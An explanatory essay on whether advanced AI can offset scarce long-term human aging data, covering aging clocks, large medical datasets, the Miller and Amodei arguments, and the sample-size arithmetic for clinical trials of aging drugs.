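# Whether more capable AI can compensate for scarce longitudinal aging data

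## The data needed to study human aging, and which of them are scarce

Aging is the accumulation of changes in the body over a lifetime, including damage to molecules and cells, that raises a person's risk of losing function, falling ill and dying. Moqri, Herzog and colleagues (2023) proposed a similar working definition in *Biomarkers of Aging for the Identification and Evaluation of Longevity Interventions*, on behalf of a consortium of researchers who want to agree on how to measure aging. Biologists have lengthened the healthy lives of laboratory animals with genetic changes, drugs and diets, so aging can be treated at least in those animals. How far it can be treated in people is unknown, but some forecasters expect advanced AI to defeat it soon.

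The usual objection to these forecasts is that aging unfolds over decades and an AI system can learn only from data that people have collected. Oreskovic's *Longevity science is on the cusp of major breakthroughs thanks to AI* (2025) reports that Haya bint Khaled bin Bandar Al Saud of the Hevolution Foundation, a nonprofit focused on aging science, called data "the key" at a conference in Riyadh in October 2025. On the same panel, Alex Zhavoronkov, whose company Insilico Medicine uses AI to develop drugs, predicted many dramatic events in the next twenty years but few in the next ten.

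"Data", though, covers records of very different kinds, and some of them are plentiful.

### The basic terms

Cross-sectional data come from measuring people of different ages once each. For example, a researcher might test the grip strength of a thousand people aged 30 to 80 in a single month and compare the old with the young. Longitudinal data come from measuring the same people repeatedly. To collect them, the researcher would have to retest the same thousand people every few years, and following the youngest to age 80 would take 50 years.

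An outcome is what ultimately matters to the person: death, disease, disability or loss of function. A broken hip is an outcome, while a poor bone scan result is only a possible sign of a future one.

The hazard is the rate at which an event occurs among people who have not yet had it. If 10 of 1,000 people aged 65 die within a year, their hazard of death is about 1 percent a year. The hazard ratio is the hazard in a treated group divided by the hazard in an untreated one, so a drug that cut those 10 deaths to 5 would have a hazard ratio of 0.5.

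Adult hazards of death follow a regular pattern, which the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz described in 1825. They rise roughly exponentially with age, doubling about every eight years:

$$h(x) \approx h(x_0) \cdot 2^{(x - x_0)/8}$$

Here $h(x)$ is the hazard at age $x$, and $x_0$ is any adult age at which the hazard is known. If the hazard is 1 percent a year at 65, the Gompertz law gives 2 percent at 73, 4 percent at 81, and an eighth of a percent at 41. A researcher who follows a thousand 41-year-olds will therefore see about one death a year. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) plotted disease rates against age in UK Biobank, a British study of half a million volunteers, and found that most also rise exponentially in old age.

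An aging clock is a statistical model that uses biological measurements to estimate a person's age, risk of death or pace of aging. From a 52-year-old woman's blood sample, a clock might estimate her age as 58. The most studied clocks use DNA methylation, chemical tags on DNA whose pattern changes with age. Researchers trained the first of these clocks to estimate calendar age and later ones to predict death or the speed of decline, as Sehgal, Borrus and colleagues (2026) describe in *Responsiveness of epigenetic aging biomarkers to longevity interventions in humans*.

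A foundation model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) describe Comet, a medical foundation model. They trained it to predict the next entry in a patient's record, whether a diagnosis, a prescription or a laboratory result, and then tested it on 78 tasks without retraining it for any of them.

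### Too few people, too few years, or the wrong kind

A dataset can fall short because it includes too few people, covers too few years, or lacks the kind of information the question requires. The remedy depends on which of these is the problem, and so does the help an AI system could give.

For plain medical histories, the number of people is no longer a problem. Comet's training data came from Epic Cosmos, a pool of anonymized records from 310 health systems that use software from the American company Epic. The pool covered more than 300 million patients as of August 2025, and Waxler and colleagues used the records of 118 million of them, which contain 115 billion medical events.

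Measurements of proteins and RNA are much scarcer than genome sequences. In June 2026, the US National Institutes of Health released data from more than 747,000 participants in its All of Us research program (NIH, 2026). The release links nearly 482,000 health records to genome sequences, but it has blood protein measurements for nearly 10,000 participants and measurements of RNA, which shows which genes are active, for nearly 9,000. This scarcity matters for aging research because proteins and RNA change with age, illness and treatment. An inherited genome stays much the same for life, so researchers can use it to learn which risks a person started with, but very little about how far their body has since declined.

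Long follow-up is scarcer than large numbers of participants. The records used to train Comet run from January 2012 to April 2025, about a fifth of an adult life. Danish disease registries cover a much longer period, and Shmatko and colleagues used them to follow 1.93 million people from 1978 to 2018, but the registries contain diagnoses, not blood chemistry. UK Biobank has both diagnoses and blood chemistry, but it began enrolling its volunteers, then aged 40 to 69, only in 2006. In July 2020, 94 percent of them were still alive, so the most important outcome, death, was still missing for nearly all of the half million. More volunteers would mean more deaths each year, which would help with some questions, but showing directly what a protein level at 45 means for someone's health at 85 requires forty years between the blood sample and the outcome.

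A study of whether a treatment slows aging would ideally combine repeated molecular measurements, a randomized treatment and recorded outcomes in the same people. Most datasets have only one or two of these.

Repeated molecular measurements of the same people are scarce. UK Biobank's first large protein dataset covers about 54,000 people, but only 1,173 have measurements from later rounds, according to *Plasma Proteomics Linking Primary and Secondary diseases* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2025). UK Biobank is closing this gap. In January 2025 it announced a plan to measure up to 5,400 proteins in 600,000 samples, including 100,000 second samples taken up to 15 years after the first. Drug companies had by then paid for half the work. The British government has since agreed to pay for the other half, according to an interview in Technology Networks. The first release, covering 150,000 participants,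 is scheduled for 2027, according to UK Biobank's *Upcoming data*.

The plan can move this fast because the blood is already in freezers. Laboratories need about a year to process 300,000 samples, which let them measure changes that took up to fifteen years to happen. Where nobody stored the blood, no amount of money can recover it. Two samples per person are also too few to distinguish a slow drift from a sudden drop between visits.

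UK Biobank also did not assign anyone a treatment. In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets the drug, so the treated and untreated groups otherwise differ only by chance. Ordinary records reflect the choices of doctors and patients. People who take a cholesterol drug tend to have higher cholesterol than people who don't, and they may also see their doctor more often, so a difference in their later health could come from the drug, their cholesterol, or their more frequent visits. Large models have the same problem. The review *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) notes that medical foundation models can predict outcomes but generally do not explicitly model how a patient's state would change under an intervention.

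Studies that give people a treatment and measure their molecules before and after tend to be small and short. Sehgal and colleagues gathered 51 such studies of diets, drugs, supplements and medical procedures into a database called TranslAGE, which holds 3,128 blood samples. At two samples per person, that is about 1,560 people, or about 30 per study, and the studies did not have to be randomized to be included. A table in *When to Trust Epigenetic Clocks* includes one study of 19 people on a program of diet, exercise and supplements for eight weeks, one of 30 people on a low-carbohydrate diet with exercise for a year and a half, and one of 14 people taking vitamins for two years. In groups this small, almost no one dies or becomes seriously ill in so short a time. That is why Sehgal and colleagues, after comparing 16 clocks across all 51 studies, still say it is unclear whether short-term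 changes in a clock are associated with better long-term health.

COSMOS, an American trial of cocoa extract and multivitamins in older adults (unrelated to Epic's similarly named database), comes close to having all the data needed. *Effects of cocoa extract supplementation and multivitamin/multimineral supplements on self-reported fractures* reports that the trial randomized 21,442 people and treated them for a median of 3.6 years. Its investigators also ran aging clocks at the start and over two years, but only on a subset of 958 people, fewer than one in twenty.

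Even so, the trial allows a comparison that is impossible almost anywhere else, between a supplement's effect on epigenetic clocks and its effect on deaths. The review *Natural-Product-Derived Antioxidants and DNA Methylation-Based Epigenetic Aging* reports that the multivitamin modestly slowed two clocks, while cocoa extract had no significant effect on any of the five tested. *Effects of cocoa extract supplementation on physical performance measures* reports that in the full trial neither supplement reduced deaths from all causes, but cocoa extract cut cardiovascular deaths by 27 percent. The effects on the clocks do not obviously match the effects on deaths, but it would be rash to conclude much more from under four years of treatment and such a small subset of participants.

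| Data | People | Repeated molecular measurement | Randomized treatment | Recorded outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Cosmos | over 300 million | routine laboratory tests only | no | yes |
| UK Biobank proteins, first dataset | about 54,000 | 1,173 people | no | yes |
| UK Biobank proteins, planned | 500,000 | 100,000 people, two samples each | no | yes |
| TranslAGE | about 1,560 (3,128 samples) | yes | in some studies | no |
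| COSMOS, whole trial | 21,442 | no | yes | yes |
| COSMOS, clock subset | 958 | yes, over two years | yes | yes |

### Why aging is harder to study than most diseases

Everybody ages, so researchers cannot compare people who are aging with people who are not, the way they can compare people with and without diabetes. They can only compare people who seem to be aging faster or slower than others.

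Comparing how fast people age requires a measurement, but no single measurement defines aging. For stroke, US regulators accept a drug's effect on blood pressure, which a cuff can measure in a minute, in place of a count of strokes. Moqri and colleagues found no validated substitute of this kind, called a surrogate endpoint, for aging. They doubt that any one molecule or test could capture aging, because its mechanisms differ between cell types, organs, individuals and populations, and a person's organs may decline at different rates. Length of life is easy to measure, but a trial that counted only deaths could miss the benefit of a treatment that added ten years of good health and barely delayed death.

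Lifelong data on human aging are hard to collect, most obviously because the subjects live as long as the researchers. A laboratory mouse lives two or three years, so a doctoral student can follow mice from birth to death before finishing a thesis. A 30-year-old scientist who enrolls 30-year-olds can expect to die at about the same time as they do. A study that follows people for life therefore has to continue after its founders die, renew its funding several times and replace outdated instruments. Even the dozen small datasets in *When to Trust Epigenetic Clocks* include two generations of methylation chip.

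Researchers can shorten the wait by enrolling people aged 70 or 75, since the Gompertz law predicts that more of them than of younger people will fall ill or die within a few years. But most of their aging has already happened, and a drug that would have worked from the age of 40 may do little for them. If the results were disappointing, researchers would not know whether the drug was ineffective or had been given too late.

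### Four tasks

How much the scarcity of data should slow an AI system down depends on the task, and "defeating aging" includes four different tasks.

One task is to predict who will fall ill or die, and roughly when, if nobody intervenes. This requires recorded outcomes for many people but not a randomized treatment, so the hundreds of millions of existing medical histories are directly useful.

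Explaining aging means working out which changes in the body cause decline and which merely accompany it. Gray hair, for example, predicts death fairly well among adults of different ages, but dyeing it does not extend life. Repeated molecular measurements matter a great deal here because they can show which changes came first, and a cause must precede its effect. Experiments that change one factor and track the others are also very important.

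Finding a treatment means picking one that would work from an enormous number of possible drugs, doses and combinations. Researchers can draw on data from cells, animals and genetics as well as human records. They can also make mistakes along the way, because they can discard a bad candidate and try another. In principle, someone could find the right drug by a lucky guess, without being able to explain why it works.

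To prove that an aging treatment works, researchers have to convince a skeptical doctor or regulator that people who take it stay healthy or alive longer than they otherwise would have. A correct guess that it works is not enough without evidence. Doctors and regulators most trust randomized comparisons with recorded outcomes, and these are the scarcest of the existing data.

An AI system could be excellent at one of these four tasks (predicting, explaining, finding a treatment and proving that it works) and stuck on another. We therefore need to ask separately for each task whether more intelligence could replace more years of observation.

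## The argument that slow data will hold AI back, premise by premise

People who doubt that AI will soon defeat aging often point to the scarcity of data, but they tend to leave some steps of the argument unstated. Written out in full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Defeating aging requires knowing what treatments do to people over years.
2. Existing data do not contain this knowledge.
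3. Nobody can deduce it from other knowledge.
4. Collecting it takes time that intelligence cannot shorten.
5. Therefore data cap progress against aging, however intelligent AI becomes.

### What each premise requires

The first premise is almost true by definition when the task is to prove that a treatment works. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, calls aging the most extreme case of a condition with slow outcomes. The premise is weaker when the task is only to find a treatment, since a lucky guess might succeed.

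The premise also depends on the kind of treatment. A 60-year-old taking a drug that only slowed aging would feel much the same after a year as they would have without it. A drug that reversed aging might give an 80-year-old the grip strength and hearing of a 50-year-old within months. That benefit would be noticeable without a decade of follow-up, although it might still take a decade to find out whether the drug caused cancer.

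The second premise, that existing data do not contain this knowledge, is certainly true of new drugs. No record can show the effects of taking a drug for twenty years if the drug is two years old. The premise is less clearly true of old drugs, because many patients in large collections of medical records have taken cholesterol or diabetes drugs for a decade or more. It holds for old drugs only if even a very good analyst cannot separate a drug's effects from those of whatever prompted the prescription.

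David Wood, who chairs the discussion group London Futurists, defends the third premise in *Solving aging* (2024). He argues that some facts have to be discovered because reasoning alone would not reveal them. The solar system has eight planets because of how it happened to form, and an astronomer who knew every law of physics would still have to count them. Wood thinks much of biology is like this, including which genes are on which chromosomes.

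By contrast, Google's AI company DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero to learn the board game Go without any data from human games. An earlier version had trained on about 160,000 games between strong human players. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, played itself 4.9 million times in three days, and then won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It needed no human data because the rules of Go completely determine who wins, whereas nobody has a complete set of rules for the human body.

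That is a good reason to doubt that an AI system could work out the effects of an aging drug by pure reasoning, but scientists rarely rely on pure reasoning. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from shapes that biologists had already determined rather than deriving them from the laws of physics. It then predicted the shapes of many proteins no one had determined. So the third premise must rule out educated guesses as well as deductions. It holds only if cells, animals, genetics and short human studies are too poor a guide to what happens in people over decades.

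Wood's point about data still applies to AlphaFold, which depended on the Protein Data Bank, an archive that biologists began assembling in 1971. Wood thinks AI would need a similar archive of treatments for aging, and there isn't one.

The fourth premise is that studying more animals doesn't shorten the time it takes to observe them age. Jacob Kimmel, co-founder of the longevity company NewLimit, gives the example of primates in *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, a 2026 article in Transformer, a publication about AI. A laboratory can run many more tests on cells if it buys more equipment, but Kimmel sees no practical way to scale up measurements of how long a primate lives.

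But the total time also depends on how many of these experiments researchers must run one after another, and on whether they must wait for subjects to die or can use an earlier sign. A better scientist might need two experiments instead of six. The fourth premise holds in full only if greater intelligence cannot help researchers run fewer experiments or find a reliable earlier sign.

### Miller's version and the replies to it

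Geoffrey Miller, a professor of evolutionary psychology, made the argument in March 2026 on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site. His post, *Artificial Superintelligence is not going to magically cure all diseases*, describes two problems.

Companies built models of language, art and music from billions of examples taken from the internet, but Miller says there is no comparable collection for human bodies. Miller also says that biology papers are no substitute, just as papers about music would not have been enough to train a model to compose it. The data would have to describe people of different ages, sexes, ethnicities and medical conditions in molecular detail. Miller later guessed that researchers have about 0.01 percent of the data they would need, but did not explain the figure.

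Feedback on aging treatments comes much more slowly than the feedback AI companies use to improve their models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's answers, and the company trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. A rater can judge a paragraph or a picture in seconds, but it takes years or decades to find out whether a treatment was good for the body, and the treatment may have thousands of possible side effects.

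Miller's feedback problem is a stronger objection than the data problem. The data problem rests on the assumption that an AI system must learn about bodies as an image generator learns about pictures, from an enormous number of examples. Human biologists have discovered useful drugs with far fewer examples, partly by reasoning about them and partly by choosing what to measure next. Miller also said that privacy law and the need for consent would make the data extremely difficult to gather. But the All of Us program has obtained consent on a large scale, though its data contain far less molecular detail than Miller has in mind. More volunteers and better privacy law would not ease the feedback problem, because the volunteers would still take decades to age.

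One commenter replied with three ways around the wait. The first was to run trillions of experiments on labs-on-a-chip, small devices that test cells or fluids in tiny channels. Miller answered that we lack the data to run them. The commenter asked why anyone would need data to run an experiment, since experiments are how people get data, which seems right. A better objection to the proposal is that cells on a chip capture little of the complexity of a living body, as Transformer points out about tissue cultures in its discussion of cancer. A trillion such experiments could all miss a harm that arises when several organs interact over twenty years.

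The commenter's second suggestion was to use short-lived animals. An AI system could try to make *C. elegans* immortal and get quick feedback, because this roundworm normally lives for only two or three weeks. It could also use zebrafish genetically altered to develop cancer in two to four weeks. Miller replied only that none of the suggestions connected to the reality of human biomedical research. The suggestion does solve the feedback problem for worms and fish, but a worm experiment cannot show whether a treatment that works in a worm also works in a person.

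The third suggestion was to simulate biology from first principles, so that a computer could run the equivalent of a trial lasting decades. Miller doubted this was feasible because the processes in a body range from molecules to whole organs and from femtoseconds to decades. A femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second, and thirty years contain about $10^{24}$ of them. Miller added that biology has no first principles comparable to the physical laws used to simulate weather. The commenter replied that atoms do obey physical laws, and that a simulation could start from them. The commenter agreed that simulating every atom would take far too much computing power today, but argued that a superintelligent system could use simplified models for the larger scales, as weather forecasters do.

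The commenter is right that there are laws to start from, but the comparison with weather also supports Miller's argument. Forecasters find out each day whether yesterday's forecast was right, and they can correct a simplified model that keeps going wrong. Someone who simulated thirty years of aging could not make such regular corrections, because the real thirty years would not have happened yet.

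Miller's broader complaint was that these proposals built "assumption on top of assumption". The commenter responded by imagining billions of scientists, all more capable than the best who ever lived, thinking for centuries of subjective time and running trillions of experiments on cells and billions on small animals. The commenter asked how many biomedical researchers, told to imagine the same thing, would call it wildly speculative that such a group could solve aging. Nobody in the thread had an answer, and a survey would have measured only the researchers' opinions.

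The two sides were closer than they sounded. The commenter thought AI could plausibly cure aging quickly if it shared human goals, but was not confident that it would. Another participant, Dylan, accepted that slow real-world experiments might be necessary, but expected them to take a decade at most. Miller had argued against a cure within a few years, so a decade of experiments would fit that argument fairly well, and would also be extraordinarily fast.

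### What Amodei grants, and the virtual biologist

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is among the best-known optimists about AI and aging, but his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* accepts much of the skeptics' argument. The essay is about what he calls "powerful AI", which means millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

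Amodei uses the economic concept of marginal returns to ask how much such a system would speed things up. The marginal return to something is the extra output from adding a little more of it while everything else stays the same. An air force with a hundred pilots and ten planes gains almost nothing from another pilot. Similarly, the marginal return to intelligence could be high in one task and close to zero in another, depending on what else the task requires. Amodei lists five things that could limit this return.

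| Limiting factor | Amodei's example | A counterpart in aging research |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals develop at a fixed speed | People take decades to grow old |
| Need for data | Physicists have too few results to choose between theories | Few trials combine molecular measurements with outcomes |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | Organs affect each other and decline at different rates |
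| Constraints from humans | Clinical trials must meet legal requirements | Healthy volunteers must consent to an unproven drug |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Perhaps none that matters soon, since some turtles live 200 years |

The example from physics comes closest to Miller's argument. Particle physicists are ingenious and have many theories, but they have too little accelerator data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Aging researchers are in a similar position, but unlike physicists, who can start collecting the results they want once they have a bigger accelerator, they would still have to wait for the people in a bigger clinic to age.

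Amodei agrees that this is slow, writing that human experiments often take years and sometimes decades. But Amodei thinks biologists mainly lack good data, more than large amounts of it, because they rarely have measurements that isolate one effect from the thousands of other things happening in a body.

Skeptical biologists often say that AI can analyze data better but cannot produce more or better data. Amodei replies that people should think of AI as a "virtual biologist" rather than a data analyst. It would do everything biologists do, including inventing ways to measure things and running experiments, by controlling laboratory robots or telling people what to do. Kimmel warns in Transformer that robots still struggle with much laboratory work because they can't match the human hand, so for now the virtual biologist would have to rely heavily on people.

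Amodei's main evidence is the history of tools such as CRISPR, a gene-editing method. Bacteria use CRISPR to defend themselves, and biologists had known about it since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realize that it could be used to edit genes in general. They lacked the idea, so smarter scientists might have got there much sooner. Amodei believes that hundreds of discoveries like this are waiting, and guesses that powerful AI could make them at least ten times as fast.

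This is good evidence that intelligence can speed up the search for treatments, but weaker evidence that it can speed up proving they work. A biologist can find out within days or weeks whether an editing tool has cut the right gene, but not whether a person will live to 100.

Amodei argues that much of the delay in clinical trials comes from drugs that barely work, since researchers need huge studies to detect small benefits. Regulators authorized COVID vaccines in about nine months partly because the vaccines worked so well, and partly because the virus was spreading so fast that many unvaccinated volunteers caught it within months of joining the trials. An aging drug with a very large effect would let researchers judge whether it works from fewer illnesses and deaths, but it would not make the untreated volunteers fall ill any sooner.

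Amodei also expects the limits to loosen over time. An AI system that at first had to rely on slow animal experiments might develop a way to learn the same things from cells, or help redesign clinical trials. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he urges regulators to prepare for AI simulation or analysis that could replace some slow steps. He also urges them to develop surrogate endpoints, which he calls particularly important for aging and diseases of the nervous system.

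Transformer argues that this is circular. AI could help show that a marker is good enough to shorten trials, but the data would have to come from human trials running at their present speed. The objection is serious, but it may apply only once for each marker. If researchers waited fifteen years to confirm that a marker predicts the benefits of treatment, they could use it to test many later drugs without repeating the wait, provided those drugs worked in similar enough ways.

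### Goodhart's law

Amodei guesses that the most important requirement for extending human life might be reliable, "non-Goodhart-able" biomarkers of aging. A biomarker is a biological measurement that indicates something about a person's health. The adjective refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it their target. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, for example, some will teach pupils how to pass the test, and the scores will rise faster than the pupils' knowledge.

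A drug search could go wrong in the same way. Suppose an AI system tests a million compounds and keeps the one that lowers an aging clock's estimate the most. Some compounds might lower the estimate by slowing aging. Others might change the chemical marks that the clock measures without slowing aging. If the second kind is easier to make, the system will probably pick one of those. A more powerful system could make the problem worse by searching more compounds and finding more extreme examples, if nobody checked the results against real outcomes.

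A non-Goodhart-able biomarker would be one that a drug could not improve without also improving the person's health. Such a marker would give researchers the fast feedback that Miller says is missing, because they could test a drug, see the result in months, change the drug and try again.

### Why success in mathematics is a poor guide

One of Miller's supporters in the EA Forum thread suspected that people overrate AI's chances against aging because they treat all difficult problems as alike. On this reasoning, a system that can solve mathematics olympiad problems will soon cure death, because both are hard. AI systems have since gone far beyond olympiads. In 2026 they proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades, and wrote some of the proofs in a formal language that a computer can check.

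A checking program confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from the ones before, and a proof that passes establishes the theorem. The program does not need to wait for anything to happen in the outside world, so an AI system can write a proof, learn that step 400 fails, repair it and try again, perhaps thousands of times in a day.

There is no such check for the claim that a drug will give a 50-year-old ten more healthy years. An AI system could produce a detailed, persuasive explanation of why the drug should work, consistent at every step with everything biologists know, and the drug might still fail because of something not yet discovered. The evidence needed to settle the question won't exist until people have taken the drug and aged.

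Researchers can check some results in aging research quickly, such as whether a molecule binds to a protein or whether a worm lives longer. AI's progress in mathematics is a reason to expect rapid progress on tasks like these and better hypotheses about what causes aging. It gives little reason to expect the final test in humans to be fast.

### A cap or a drag

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion depends on what "cap" means. New data arrive every year as people age, so a lack of data can delay a treatment without preventing it forever. The question is whether the delay has a fixed minimum.

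A bottleneck, in the strict sense, is a limit beyond which more intelligence doesn't bring the result any closer, while a drag only reduces how much intelligence helps. This distinction came up in a discussion of *The costs of caution*, another EA Forum post. One participant said that vast numbers of AI researchers would speed up medicine but perhaps not advance it by a century, because trials and manufacturing would hold it back, as they did with COVID vaccines. Another agreed that these would slow progress but thought medicine could still jump forward by a century.

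A simple formula shows how both could be reasonable. Suppose researchers develop a treatment in rounds, each consisting of some work followed by a wait for results:

$$T = n\left(w + \frac{r}{k}\right)$$

Here $T$ is the total time, $n$ is the number of rounds, $w$ is the wait in each round, $r$ is the time people would need to do each round's work without AI, and $k$ is how many times faster AI makes that work. If researchers need six rounds, each with three years of work and five years of waiting, they will take 48 years without AI and about 32 years if AI makes the work ten times as fast. Even if the work took no time, the waiting would take 30 years. With the wait and the number of rounds fixed, data are a bottleneck in the strict sense.

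But AI might also change the other numbers. If better hypotheses let researchers finish in two rounds, the total would fall to less than 11 years, even with five-year waits. Testing many candidates at once could also reduce the number of rounds, and a trustworthy biomarker would shorten each wait. Amodei makes roughly this argument. He says that experiments have an unavoidable delay and that researchers must repeat them some minimum number of times, but can run a great many in parallel.

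On this view, scarce data mostly just slows the search for a treatment, because intelligence can reduce the number of failed attempts. It is closer to a true bottleneck for proving that a treatment works. Even a perfect first guess needs one round of human testing, and without a reliable early marker, that round lasts as long as the outcome takes to appear. Amodei concedes in a footnote that AI might double the human lifespan within five to ten years without anyone being able to tell by then.

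## How many people and years a trial of an aging drug needs

If even a perfect first guess needs one round of human testing, the fourth premise depends on how short that round can be. We can work out much of this with arithmetic. The shortest possible round ranges from under a year for a drug that made old people young to a decade or more for one that slightly slowed their aging.

### Counting deaths

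In the simplest trial, half the volunteers take the drug, the other half take a placebo (an inactive pill), and the researchers wait to see who dies. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of deaths more than on the number of volunteers, because someone who is still alive at the end reveals little about the difference between the groups. In 1983 the statistician David Schoenfeld published a formula for the number of deaths such a trial needs, which Oncostat's *Sample Size computation methods for survival endpoints* derives:

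$$d = \frac{4\,(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2}{(\ln HR)^2}$$

Here $d$ is the total number of deaths in both groups, and $\ln HR$ is the natural logarithm of the hazard ratio. Researchers usually accept a 5 percent chance that a useless drug will appear to help or harm, which makes $z_\alpha$ 1.96. If they want a 90 percent chance of detecting the effect they expect, $z_\beta$ is 1.28. The 4 comes from splitting the volunteers evenly between the two groups.

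For a hazard ratio of 0.8, the formula gives about 844 deaths. If the drug did nothing, each death would be equally likely to occur in either group, and the number in the treated group would typically differ from half the total, 422, by about 14.5. With a hazard ratio of 0.8, the expected split is about 375 deaths in the treated group and 469 in the other. The treated group's count is then 47 below half, or 3.24 times the typical chance variation. Researchers need 1.96 times that variation to treat the result as more than chance, and the remaining 1.28 is a margin in case chance makes the drug look less effective than it is.

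Trials of weaker drugs need far more deaths to detect an effect, because halving the logarithm of the hazard ratio quadruples the number required. A hazard ratio of 0.9 requires about 3,790 deaths, compared with about 88 for a hazard ratio of 0.5.

A trial needs the same number of deaths whatever the age of its volunteers, but reaching that number takes much longer with young volunteers. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) gives the chance of dying within a year as 0.39 percent at age 50, 4.6 percent at 80 and 5.1 percent at 81. The risk rises twelvefold from 50 to 80, doubling about every 8.4 years, which is close to the Gompertz law.

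The table below uses round death rates of 5 percent a year for 80-year-olds and 0.4 percent for 50-year-olds, and allows for the lower rate in the treated group. A person-year is one person followed for one year. The second column uses the Gompertz law to convert each hazard ratio into an age difference. For example, halving someone's hazard gives them the risk of a person eight years younger.

| Hazard ratio | Same risk as someone younger by | Deaths needed | Person-years at age 80 | Person-years at age 50 |
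|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.2 years | 3,790 | 80,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.8 | 2.6 years | 844 | 19,000 | 234,000 |
| 0.5 | 8 years | 88 | 2,300 | 29,000 |

Real trials would need somewhat more people or years. They usually turn away people who are already seriously ill, so their volunteers die less often than the general population. Some volunteers also stop taking the pills.

### When more people can replace more years

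A trial that needs 19,000 person-years could follow 19,000 people for one year or about 3,800 for five. Norn Group's essay *How to Design a Clinical Trial for Aging* describes the same tradeoff, in which lengthening a trial from one year to five cuts the number of volunteers to about a fifth. In principle, researchers could instead follow 225,000 people aged 80 for one month.

So the fourth premise is false for this kind of drug. A sponsor with enough money can get an answer sooner by enrolling more people, although few do. Extending a trial usually costs less than recruiting more volunteers, at least until most participants have had the event being studied, according to NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator*, a guide from an Indian veterinary epidemiology institute.

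Researchers can also collect events faster by counting illnesses as well as deaths. Norn Group proposes a composite endpoint, which records the first of several age-related events in each person. If 2 percent of volunteers develop dementia each year, 2 percent develop cancer and 2 percent develop cardiovascular disease, about 6 percent will develop at least one of the three, and the trial will need about a third as many people as a trial of one disease. By comparison, 1.3 percent of Americans aged 65 die within a year.

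*Clinical Trials Targeting Aging and Age-Related Multimorbidity* (Espeland, Crimmins and colleagues, 2017) worked out how quickly older people accumulated chronic diseases in three large studies and concluded that such trials are feasible. But adding diseases to a composite outcome helps only if the drug prevents most of them. *Endpoints for geroscience clinical trials* warns that a composite can hide a drug's effect if the drug changes only some of its components, or improves some and worsens others.

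Norn Group imagines a drug called rejuvecin that cuts cancer by 40 percent, cardiovascular events by 15 percent, severe kidney disease by 10 percent and dementia by 5 percent. A rough calculation put the combined hazard ratio at 0.87 and the trial size at about 9,100 people. A simulation using the same assumptions put them at about 0.80 and 5,000 people over five years. Either trial would be smaller than separate trials for heart disease, kidney disease or dementia, but a trial for cancer alone might be cheaper still, so a company with such a drug would be tempted to develop it as a cancer drug and never test it against aging.

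### A drug that slows aging

The calculations so far assume that the drug lowers the hazard by the same proportion from the first day to the last. Drugs that lower blood pressure come fairly close to doing this, but a drug that only slowed aging would not.

The benefit of a drug that slows aging starts at zero and grows over time. If one of two 80-year-olds with the same risk of dying starts taking a drug that slows aging by 10 percent, a year later that person will have aged by about eleven months and the other by twelve. Their risks will still be almost identical, and it will take a decade for them to be a full year apart.

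Under the Gompertz law, the untreated person's hazard after $t$ years is $h_0 e^{bt}$, where $h_0$ is the hazard at the start and $b$ is the slope, the rate at which the hazard climbs. If the drug lowers the slope by $D$, the treated person's hazard is $h_0 e^{(b-D)t}$. Dividing the second by the first gives the hazard ratio:

$$HR(t) = e^{-Dt}, \qquad \ln HR(t) = -Dt$$

Over a trial lasting $T$ years, the logarithm averages $-DT/2$. Putting this average into Schoenfeld's formula gives the deaths needed. If a fraction $h$ of the volunteers die each year, $N$ volunteers supply about $hNT$ deaths, so the number of volunteers needed is roughly:

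$$N \approx \frac{16\,(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2}{D^2\,h\,T^3}$$

The trial length is cubed because a longer trial helps in two ways. It collects more deaths, and each death is more informative because the two groups have had longer to diverge. Doubling the length cuts the number of volunteers needed by a factor of eight.

Suppose the slope is 0.085, so the hazard doubles about every eight years, and the drug cuts the slope by 10 percent, so $D$ is 0.0085. The hazard ratio falls only to 0.975 after three years and to 0.92 after ten. If 5 percent of volunteers die each year, a ten-year trial needs about 47,000 people and a three-year trial needs about 1.7 million, about eighty times as many as COSMOS, the cocoa and multivitamin trial.

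Better drugs make the numbers more manageable, but less than one might expect:

| Effect on the slope | 3-year trial | 5-year trial | 10-year trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut by 10 percent | 1.7 million people | 370,000 | 47,000 |
| Cut by half | 69,000 | 15,000 | 1,900 |
| Cut to zero | 17,000 | 3,700 | 470 |

The last row describes a drug that completely stops the hazard from rising. A trial that counted only deaths would still need 17,000 people aged about 80 to detect this effect within three years, and about 465,000 to detect it within one. It would need this many because the drug would not make the volunteers any younger, so they would still die at the rate of 80-year-olds.

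These figures undercount deaths by holding the death rate at 5 percent a year, although it roughly triples between ages 80 and 90. They also fail to remove people who have died from the number still at risk, which overcounts deaths and offsets most of the first error. The formula assumes that half the volunteers die in ten years, and 56 percent of Americans who reach 80 die before 90, according to Arias and colleagues. With the death rates from their table, the ten-year trial needs a little under 40,000 people instead of 47,000.

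Averaging the effect over the trial is another simplification. Schoenfeld's formula assumes a constant hazard ratio, so a delayed effect invalidates it, according to NIVEDI. If the benefit were expected to grow, the analysis would give later deaths more weight, because the drug would have had more time to prevent them. The best possible weighting replaces the 16 in the formula with 12, a reduction of a quarter, but the three-year trial would still need about 1.3 million people.

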